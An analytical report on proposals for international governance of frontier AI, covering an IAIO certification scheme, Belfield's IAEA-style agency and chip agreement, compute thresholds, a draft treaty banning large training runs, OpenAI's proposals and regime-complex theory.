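States with leading AI companies have most of the knowledge needed to write the standard, and could write it to suit those companies. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. One option in the proposal is to reserve board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because those states might not join without extra influence. Other states and experts from civil society would balance that influence.

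FATF's record offers some evidence that founders do not fully control such a body. Lawfare reports that Morse found at least eighteen official US allies had appeared on the grey list, partly because members can intervene only on narrow technical points. But the June 2026 list did not include any of the G7 countries that helped create FATF, though this may simply be because they have better financial controls. FATF has also reviewed the United States and planned to publish the results in December 2026.

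Weak states could also pass laws to win a certificate and then fail to enforce them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had provisions in all four areas it examined, at least for some sectors. However, the bodies with enforcement powers were generally not the ones responsible for AI. An audit of the laws alone would overstate how well these countries supervise AI.

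Trager and colleagues propose assessing outcomes as well as laws, as FATF does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach to rules for AI agents. A country can reach the third of its five tiers with policy arrangements alone, but needs regulatory action to reach the top two. Its assessment of cross-border enforcement relies on public searches. An IAIO would need to see regulators' files and interview their staff, since regulators rarely publish the cases they decided not to pursue.

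### A major power that stays out

If the IAIO decided by consensus, as FATF does, a few friendly governments could protect a large state from losing its certificate. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had still not put the country on its black or grey list by February 2026, according to Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026). The EU, which did not need FATF's agreement, has put Russia on its own black list.

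Trager and colleagues expect the major powers to disagree, so they leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, a private non-profit body or a partnership of governments and companies. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the IAIO and use their trade rules to draw in others. This could work if the United States, the EU and China all took part. If the United States or China stayed out, the founders could still set a common standard for their own markets, but the country outside could keep training models as it liked, much as the United States has licensed seabed exploration without joining UNCLOS.

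*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the American think tank CFR, argues that events in 2025 ended the hope of a single global system and that companies should learn to work with incompatible national rules. This fairly describes what governments have done since 2023, but it is less helpful to a country harmed by a foreign model, which still has to deal with a regulator it did not choose. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews the aviation and shipping bodies and concludes that existing institutions cannot simply be copied for AI.

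Governments could also adopt the audit without the trade ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FATF's peer reviews as a way to bring national rules on computing power into line without a formal treaty. A major power might accept reviews more readily than a system that could shut its companies out of foreign markets. The reviews would show other governments where that country's oversight was weak, and each government could then decide whether to restrict the country's products.

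## Other designs for AI: an inspectorate, a network of institutes and a body led by the major powers

The IAIO would assess governments and leave them to oversee companies. Other designs would have an international body check training runs, chips or data centres itself, roughly as the IAEA checks nuclear material. The national regulator and the international body would then oversee the same companies. This overlap is deliberate, and the proposals differ mainly over which authority makes the final decision.

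### Four institutions that depend on one another

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out four institutions, each of which makes up for a weakness in another.

| Institution | What it supplies | What it lacks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation of frontier AI | Legal power over companies | Knowledge of what other countries allow |
| International AI Agency | Common standards and outside checks | A penalty |
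| Secure Chips Agreement | A penalty, the loss of advanced chips | A way to judge who deserves it |
| Allied public-private project | A single guarded site for the largest training runs | Authority over rival projects |

National regulators would first require notice of each large training run and later a risk assessment. Eventually, a company might need their approval for the run, and then for the model's release. If a company refused to comply, governments would stop it from accumulating advanced chips. No country appears to license training yet, so the other institutions would depend on national rules that governments still have to write.

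The agency would write safeguards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI, a mandate Belfield takes from the IAEA's statute. It would look at firms and data centres as well as governments. Belfield describes this as a difference of degree from the IAIO, and expects the agency to grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes.

The chip agreement copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which parties may not export nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. Parties would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. There would be few exporters, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state could not easily prepare by stockpiling chips, because each generation is soon outdated. The rule would also discourage regulatory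 arbitrage, because a country that hoped to attract developers with weak rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven", would have no chips to offer them.

The fourth institution would be a joint project of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, and would gradually take over the largest training runs. Belfield ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. The one for legitimacy looks generous, because Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions, while allies are notified or consulted and can leave if they dislike the result. The project's closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield acknowledges is notorious for delays and overspending.

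Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments disagree about the danger and that software is much harder to control than uranium. Belfield replies that model evaluations will provide evidence of the danger, and that training a frontier model takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity. The second reply is persuasive for training but not for a finished model, which anyone who obtains the files can copy. The agency would therefore have to act before or during training to be much use. The plan also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need the most computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

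### Computing power as the trigger

Nearly all these designs use the number of calculations in training to determine which models to regulate. A regulator can estimate that number before training starts, but often learns what a model can do only afterwards. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared the thresholds in earlier proposals, including those of the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, the treaty drafter Tolga Bilge and the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds a draft treaty published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

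| Law or proposal | Calculations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation begins |
| Draft treaty | 10²² | The state must report the run in advance |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | The state must license the model |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation begins |
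| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties for models with systemic risk |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban |
| President Biden's order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | The company must report the run |

Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 1.9 × 10²¹ calculations to train GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2022. The lowest threshold in the table would therefore have covered GPT-2, while the highest would have excluded GPT-4.

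Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall. Belfield expects governments to raise it over time so that it still covers only a handful of companies. But as algorithms improve, developers need fewer calculations to reach the same ability, which is a reason to lower it. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators review the threshold every couple of months. The choice depends on what makes a model dangerous. A rising threshold follows the newest models, which suits dangers from abilities that nobody has seen before, but if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall because developers can reach that ability with fewer calculations every year.

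It is also unclear which calculations a threshold should count. Developers increasingly improve a model after its initial training, or let it calculate for longer when it answers a question, and a threshold for initial training misses both. The alternatives also have problems, because there is no standard measure of training data quality and a threshold based on expected abilities requires the regulator to predict them.

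### A ban on the largest training runs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would leave national regulators much less to decide than the other designs would. It appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. The treaty's drafters say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they call their numbers guesses.

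The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. It also forbids more than 10²³ calculations of post-training, the further training of an existing model. It counts all new training of models built before the treaty as post-training, so companies could adjust today's frontier models a little but could not train successors. Developers must notify a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴, and give it the training code and access to the data. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. Runs below 10²² need no approval from the agency.

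The ISIA may order a pause in a permitted training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft leaves the agency to decide what is worrisome and when training may resume. The agency's Director-General can also change the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

Hardware rules support these limits. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where the agency would monitor how the clusters are used. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agency would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and could have machines switched off if it could not reliably check their use.

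The chip rule supports the two training limits unequally. The draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion calculations a second, so the largest exempt cluster manages about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Running at full speed, it would reach the ban on new models after:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

At 40 per cent of full speed, the exempt cluster would need five years, by which time the model would probably be long out of date. But the cluster would pass the post-training limit in 73 days at full speed, or six months at 40 per cent. If the drafters want the chip rule to enforce that limit too, the exempt cluster looks too large.

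The most intrusive provisions of the If Anyone Builds It draft concern research. They would ban some work on better training methods and more efficient chips, including publishing or teaching it. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers and track where they work and live. Such rules would raise serious questions about free speech in many democracies. The draft's notes mention a 1979 case in which the US government tried to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the suit before the Supreme Court could rule on the secrecy law.

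### What auditors and inspectors would look at

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that relies more on examining the developer and less on counting chips. Above a compute threshold, auditors would check the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

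The pause therefore depends on a judgement that the tests do not yet support well. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The UK's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" of safety. According to the researcher Luca Righetti, a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

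Because so many results will be inconclusive, who bears the burden of proof could matter more than the tests. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model justifies a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their models are safe. An uncertain result would let a company continue under Righetti's approach but stop it under Miotti and Wasil's. A treaty that refers only to unacceptable risk would leave the institutes to argue during a training run about which side has to prove its case.

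Inspectors can count hardware more easily than they can judge a model, but they learn less from it. Belfield stresses how large and visible the data centres are. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) objects that outsiders can see little of the training inside them. An inspector can find the building and count the chips fairly easily, but needs the operator's records or some form of technical monitoring to learn what the chips are calculating.

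Earlier inspection systems took a long time to gain access. The IAEA opened in 1957 with safeguards for research reactors and small power plants, and its members agreed on a model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the first agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence. In the 1990s American drug companies, worried about their trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI inspectorate could face resistance from both governments and companies, since frontier models have military and commercial value.

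Belfield therefore proposes that the agency start by comparing what companies publish with what independent evaluators find, then try remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors to check a random sample of chips. This order would be easier for governments to accept, but it may be too slow. By the paper's figures, the computing power used for a leading model grew 10,000-fold in the three years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, while the IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

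The If Anyone Builds It draft would have full inspections from the start. If a majority of the Executive Council approved, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, about the notice the IAEA usually gives under its Additional Protocol. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year to each country. However, the inspected state would have to approve the members of the team. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent delay, but a state could still obstruct visits by approving too few of them.

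### The body that OpenAI backed

OpenAI has wanted an international body for some time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the 2026 AI Impact Summit that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, responded to a question about the meeting by telling reporters in Washington that the United States could use its lead to build a global body in which China might take part. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that he also compared the body to the IAEA and suggested linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute that tests AI models, with its counterparts abroad. White House officials had earlier indicated that they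 would reject worldwide governance of AI.

The comparison with the IAEA left the proposed body's job unclear. According to Claims Journal, Lehane described the IAEA as setting safety standards to prevent the spread of weapons, but the agency only advises on safety and uses its inspectors only for weapons safeguards. A network of testing institutes is closer to the IAEA's advisory work than to its inspections.

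OpenAI published its written proposals, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. They would eventually require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The international network would develop shared testing methods and could later help governments assess whether agreed safeguards were working.

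Six days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) went further and called for an international organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier document. If the international body decided that a model's release should be delayed, CAISI would have no power to delay it, so Congress or the president would have to act. OpenAI could answer that elected politicians should make such a decision anyway, and that it wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually. Even so, a government with no standing power to delay a release would struggle to keep an international promise to slow down.

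Altman took the idea to the G7 summit in France, where the heads of several AI companies discussed a standards forum with government leaders on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE noted that the proposal left open how the rules would be enforced, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers something closer to the FAA. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society also helped write the standards.

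China became less prominent in the plan over these weeks. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described a US-led framework "built on democratic values" and did not mention China. The June blueprint had also asked for stronger export controls on chips. Such a forum could still admit China later, but Beijing would have little reason to join one that the US leads and presents as a democratic alternative. The dialogue that the two governments announced in September is separate.

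### When the regulator and the international body disagree

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Its national regulator approves the run, but the international body thinks it is too dangerous.

Under Belfield's design, the agency could find that A's oversight falls short, and the parties to the chip agreement would then stop selling A advanced chips. But the company would use chips it already has and could finish training within months. The penalty would affect A only when it needed the next generation of chips. Belfield also discusses chips that work only with continuing authorisation from outside, so withdrawing authorisation could halt the training run. Whoever issued that authorisation would hold more power than the agency, and few governments would willingly let a foreign authority switch off their data centres.

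The network of institutes could order a pause, but A's own institute would presumably belong to it. If the network decided by consensus, A could protect its company by blocking the pause. If a majority could overrule A, the pause would still bind the company only if A's domestic law gave it effect. Without such a law, national and international authority would conflict, because the company would hold a valid national permission while facing an international order to stop.

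The draft treaty is the clearest. The planned run is 300 times larger than the treaty's limit, so A's regulator would have no power to approve it. For smaller runs that the treaty permits, the agency's order to pause would prevail. If A ignored the order, another party could complain. A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand that A give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

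Five of the Council's 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none of them has a veto. Eight votes are enough for an inspection and ten to exempt some types of AI from the training limits, so the ten elected members could do either even if all five permanent members objected. The lack of a veto would avoid the deadlock that can follow when the IAEA refers a state to the Security Council, but it would also make the treaty much harder for the United States or China to accept.

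OpenAI's June blueprint would leave the decision to the company. CAISI's findings would not be binding, and the company would only have to disclose them and explain its response. An international forum could threaten to withhold technology from a country, but that threat would mean little to the United States, where most of the technology comes from.

### If a leading state stays out

Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The chip agreement would then be the main way to slow Chinese development. Unlike a plain export ban, it would let China regain access to the chips if it met certain conditions, but it would also give China a reason to make its own. Writing in 2024, Belfield considered Chinese self-sufficiency years or even decades away. If it comes sooner,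 the agreement would lose most of its effect on China, the country it matters most for.

An American refusal would be worse for this design, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and American officials would run the joint project. Belfield considers whether the allies could build their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, but regards that as very much second best, partly because several allies depend on the United States for their defence.

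A network of institutes would have no right to examine developers in a country that is not a party. Those developers might still agree to audits, as some now let foreign institutes test their models, but a voluntary audit would not give the network the power to pause their work. Parties might also become less willing to pause their own developers while a rival carried on.

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, parties would normally refuse to supply non-parties with AI chips or the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that any state, party or not, was building a superintelligent AI or about to start, a party could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. The draft calls for sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in an emergency. The Executive Council would review an attack but would not have to authorise it in advance. A state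 could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large clusters, but it could still be attacked afterwards.

The drafters base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers dispute how far the article allows a state to strike first, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Parties could promise not to treat such strikes on one another as aggression, but non-parties would not have agreed to this.

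The practical danger is greater than the legal one, because the states most able to build such a system also have nuclear weapons. The drafters accept the risk of war because they consider a single superintelligent AI as dangerous as a large nuclear exchange. A government that shares their view could reasonably prefer a small chance of war to an unsupervised project. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller or further away would see the treaty as the greater threat to peace and would probably refuse to sign it.

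## One central body or several overlapping ones

Most proposals for governing frontier AI would put one new organisation at the centre. Their supporters usually treat overlap between authorities as a fault that a central body could correct. Political scientists disagree about this, and some think several loosely connected bodies work better than one, or at least better than any single body that governments would agree to create.

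### Seeds under five sets of rules

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) examines what happens as international institutions multiply. In political science, a regime is the set of rules and procedures that states follow on a subject. A regime complex is a set of overlapping regimes on one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. A decision in one regime does not automatically apply in another, and usually no court can settle which regime prevails.

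Their example is the control of plant genes. For most of history, almost anybody could take a seed from another country and breed from it. By the mid-1990s, five sets of rules applied:

- A treaty of 1961 gave commercial breeders rights over the new varieties they produced.
- The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a non-binding undertaking in 1983 that declared all plant genes, wild or bred, the common heritage of mankind.
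- An international network of crop research centres kept seed samples in gene banks that were open to everyone.
- The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognised each state's control over its own genetic resources and called for users to share the benefits.
- A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement of 1994 required members to protect new plant varieties with patents or an equivalent system.

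Mostly the same governments joined the biodiversity convention and the WTO, but they sent environment ministries to one and trade ministries to the other. As a result, the two agreements partly contradicted each other.

Governments also engaged in forum shopping, choosing the negotiating body likely to give them the best result. Developing countries preferred the FAO, where they held a majority, while the United States used trade talks, where it could offer access to its market. Forum shopping resembles regulatory arbitrage, except that governments are choosing where to make rules. Raustiala and Victor add that states sometimes deliberately write a conflicting rule to force another body to change its own.

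The gene banks had the most practical trouble. Their samples had been free to all, but the biodiversity convention now let countries of origin control access. The banks tried treating samples collected before and after 1992 differently, but this was expensive and difficult because a modern crop may descend from dozens of strains from different countries. After about a decade, governments agreed on an FAO treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a shared pool. Companies that sell products bred from the pool pay part of their profits into a conservation fund.

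Overlap therefore gave poorer countries somewhere to press claims that they could not win in trade talks, and negotiators learned from the banks' experience what the treaty had to fix. But plant breeders worked under incompatible rules for years, and some of the conflict continued after the treaty. The WTO was due to review its rules on plant varieties in 1998 and had barely started by the end of 2003.

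### Whether loosely linked bodies adapt better

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue more strongly for overlap. They expect a single comprehensive body only where the most powerful states want broadly the same thing across a whole subject. Where interests differ, governments form smaller clubs and use existing organisations, creating a regime complex. Such a complex can adapt more easily when the science and politics are uncertain, because one part can change without renegotiating the rest.

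Climate policy offers some support for this. The World Bank went ahead with a large fund against deforestation while UN talks on the subject were stalled. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had reduced warming gases much more than the Kyoto Protocol, which states wrote to reduce them. However, a club that is easy to start can also be easy to neglect. The Bush administration created a six-country partnership on clean technology as an alternative to Kyoto, but Keohane and Victor report that it never achieved much of its potential, partly because some officials in the same administration opposed any effort to limit warming.

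Loosely linked bodies must still meet several criteria, including coherence, effectiveness and accountability, and Keohane and Victor concluded that the existing climate arrangements did not meet them. In lecture slides with the same title, Keohane (2010) conceded that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better, but called regime complexes "the best we can do under present political circumstances".

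The argument is therefore about what governments will accept. A supporter of a central body for AI could agree with it and still think that the United States and China both fear dangerous models enough to want the same rules. If the two countries do not want the same rules, the realistic alternative to several bodies is a weak central one.

### The case for and against one body for AI

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) applied this debate to AI by looking at the history of other international institutions.

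One advantage of a central body is political weight. Separate environmental treaties have worked against each other for long periods. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its parties took almost three decades to agree on a correction. The WTO, by contrast, is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. A strong body can therefore also hold back work on subjects outside its own. Governments might drop the import bans proposed for the International AI Organization for fear of breaching WTO rules.

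A central body would also be easier to take part in and to staff. Every separate organisation holds meetings, asks for reports and needs its own staff. Small countries and campaign groups cannot send people to all of them, and AI bodies have to compete for the same few technical experts.

The main objection to a central body is that it would take too long to set up. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. That comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also produced the agreement on intellectual property and the WTO itself. But Cihon and colleagues expect agreement on AI to be especially slow, because a few states have far more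 at stake than the rest and companies know much more than governments.

A central body may be brittle. Companies have only one organisation to lobby, and its rules may be hard to change when the technology does. If it fails publicly, governments may be unwilling to try again. Several separate bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. This offers less protection for AI than it might seem, because many of the existing bodies depend on the same few governments and companies. Separate bodies also do not prevent capture, since rich companies can lobby in every forum and their critics cannot.

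Wide membership also tends to produce shallow rules. Negotiators gave the Paris Agreement on climate change few legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left. One alternative is to divide a subject among smaller agreements. For autonomous weapons, separate agreements might cover testing, liability and limits on use, and a major power could join some without accepting all.

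Cihon and colleagues do not choose between one central body and several overlapping ones. They would welcome an adaptable central body with a manageable mandate, but warn that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better attempts. Their historical evidence consists of selected examples, which can show that each effect happens but not how often.

Under one proposal, governments would first monitor whether existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies cooperate, and whether they fill gaps without a central authority. Researchers could survey officials, map the links between organisations and use language software to find contradictions between texts. This would give the debate better evidence, though the proposal sets no level of conflict at which governments should centralise.

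### Building a rival body

A central body would reduce forum shopping only if states stayed in it, and powerful states have the most freedom to go elsewhere. According to Cihon and colleagues, the United States has led most of the successful moves from one forum to another. For example, developed countries resisted efforts to address intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, and moved the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

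Forum shopping can also break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines turned to a new forum and won a ban, the Ottawa Treaty. Activists frustrated by slow UN talks on autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. But the states whose weapons matter most may stay away from the new forum.

Dissatisfied states sometimes set up a new institution to challenge the rules of the old one. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called this competitive regime creation in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), an article that Guey and colleagues use to interpret WAICO, the organisation China has proposed. A rival body gives its founders bargaining power even if it does little, because members of the old body may offer concessions to keep them from leaving. But it can also leave two sets of rules that neither side will give up. Some industrialised countries did something similar in 1984, when they coordinated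 their own seabed licences outside UNCLOS.

### What researchers have counted

AI already has a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions. In a 2025 working paper, *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence*, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred of them. Guey and colleagues summarise the result as a field with no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and a weak division of labour. They note that the working paper maps how institutions relate but not what they value, and that its data predate the newest bodies. The weak division of labour suggests duplicated work, but a count of institutions cannot show whether that duplication is harmful.

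The June 2026 study of WAICO covers only 15 arrangements, but it records how they admit members. The Global Partnership on AI asks its members to share democratic values, while UN bodies admit any state, though they refer to human rights. None of the eight Western-led arrangements made development a central aim, whereas six of the other seven did.

The finding that WAICO would fill an empty position depends partly on which scores Guey and colleagues count as central. Their chart places only a 2023 Chinese declaration beside WAICO. But UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to every state, has the top score for development and scores +1 on their scale from rights and safety to sovereignty and development. They treat that score as near the centre, yet they group the OECD's principles, which score −1, with the rights-and-safety side. If they had likewise grouped UNESCO's recommendation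 with the sovereignty-and-development side, WAICO would share its position with a UN instrument.

The study acknowledges other limits. It did not formally test whether other researchers would assign the same scores, it chose the two main axes in advance, and it judged WAICO by its founders' stated plans.

They also doubt that WAICO is simply a rival to existing bodies, and think it fits best as a caucus where developing countries agree on a common position to take to other forums. They predict that its members will mostly be developing countries, that it will set no political conditions for joining, and that few members will also belong to the Global Partnership. All three could come true whether WAICO became a rival or a caucus. Rules that deliberately contradicted those of existing bodies would be better evidence of rivalry.

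### Joining separate bodies without merging them

Governments can also keep the bodies separate and improve the connections between them. *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Abbott, 2013) recommends that leading organisations build stronger links, support weak institutions and encourage new ones where there are gaps.

A treaty can include a deference clause, which states that another treaty takes priority. When states negotiated a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms, they argued at length over a clause to protect WTO rules. A clear clause can prevent two bodies from giving contradictory orders. However, Raustiala and Victor note that lawyers dispute whether such clauses work, and negotiators who disagree may settle for vague words, such as the duty not to "undermine" other ocean bodies. If the body with priority has no rule on an activity,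 deferring to it leaves that activity unregulated.

Secretariats can often agree to divide work without a new treaty. For example, the UN's climate science panel provides the methods that parties to the climate convention use to report emissions, and the World Bank helps manage that treaty's funds. Such agreements can reduce duplication and stop each organisation from assuming that the other is handling a problem, which is a risk with reactors at sea. They cannot settle disputes between member states, and in the case of plant genes, even ministries of the same government disagreed.

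If authorities shared filings and data, a company could report an AI incident once to every authority that needs to know. This would reduce duplicate reporting and warn authorities that might otherwise not hear of the incident. It would not help if nobody detected the incident or if the authorities ignored the report. In climate policy, *Accountability challenges in the transnational regime complex for climate change* says monitoring remains an urgent problem despite a rapid increase in data.

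A shared form also needs shared definitions. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appear most distinctively near "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The top word was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China, where the word for safety also means security. They argue that the three are regulating different things under one name. Word patterns do not show how regulators behave, and the American texts include President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. Authorities could agree to report deaths or break-ins without agreeing on what safety means, but they would find it much harder to share a certificate that a model is "safe".

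In a joint review, several regulators examine one product together, as the American and Canadian nuclear regulators have done with a small reactor. This helps regulators with few specialists and makes it less likely that all of them will repeat one authority's mistake, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Each regulator can still reach its own decision, and a joint review cannot cover a product whose maker and home government refuse access.

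Under conditional recognition, an authority accepts another's decision if that decision meets certain standards. California and a group of northeastern states wrote their carbon trading laws to allow credits from abroad under their own rules. Recognition saves repeated work and gives outsiders a reason to meet the standard, though a weak one if the benefit is small. When Keohane and Victor wrote, prices in the northeastern market were so low that they were unlikely to change much behaviour. Recognition also does little to influence a state that does not need access, or one so important that others cannot realistically refuse its certificates.

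Only a tribunal with power over both bodies can settle a conflict of authority when neither will give way. The WTO has a strong system for settling trade disputes, but a body whose rules conflict with trade law might not trust WTO judges to be neutral. The Seabed Disputes Chamber can hear cases against the International Seabed Authority but cannot make the United States withdraw a rival licence. A tribunal also needs a rule to apply. If neither body's treaty covers an activity, the judges can point out the gap, but governments have to fill it.
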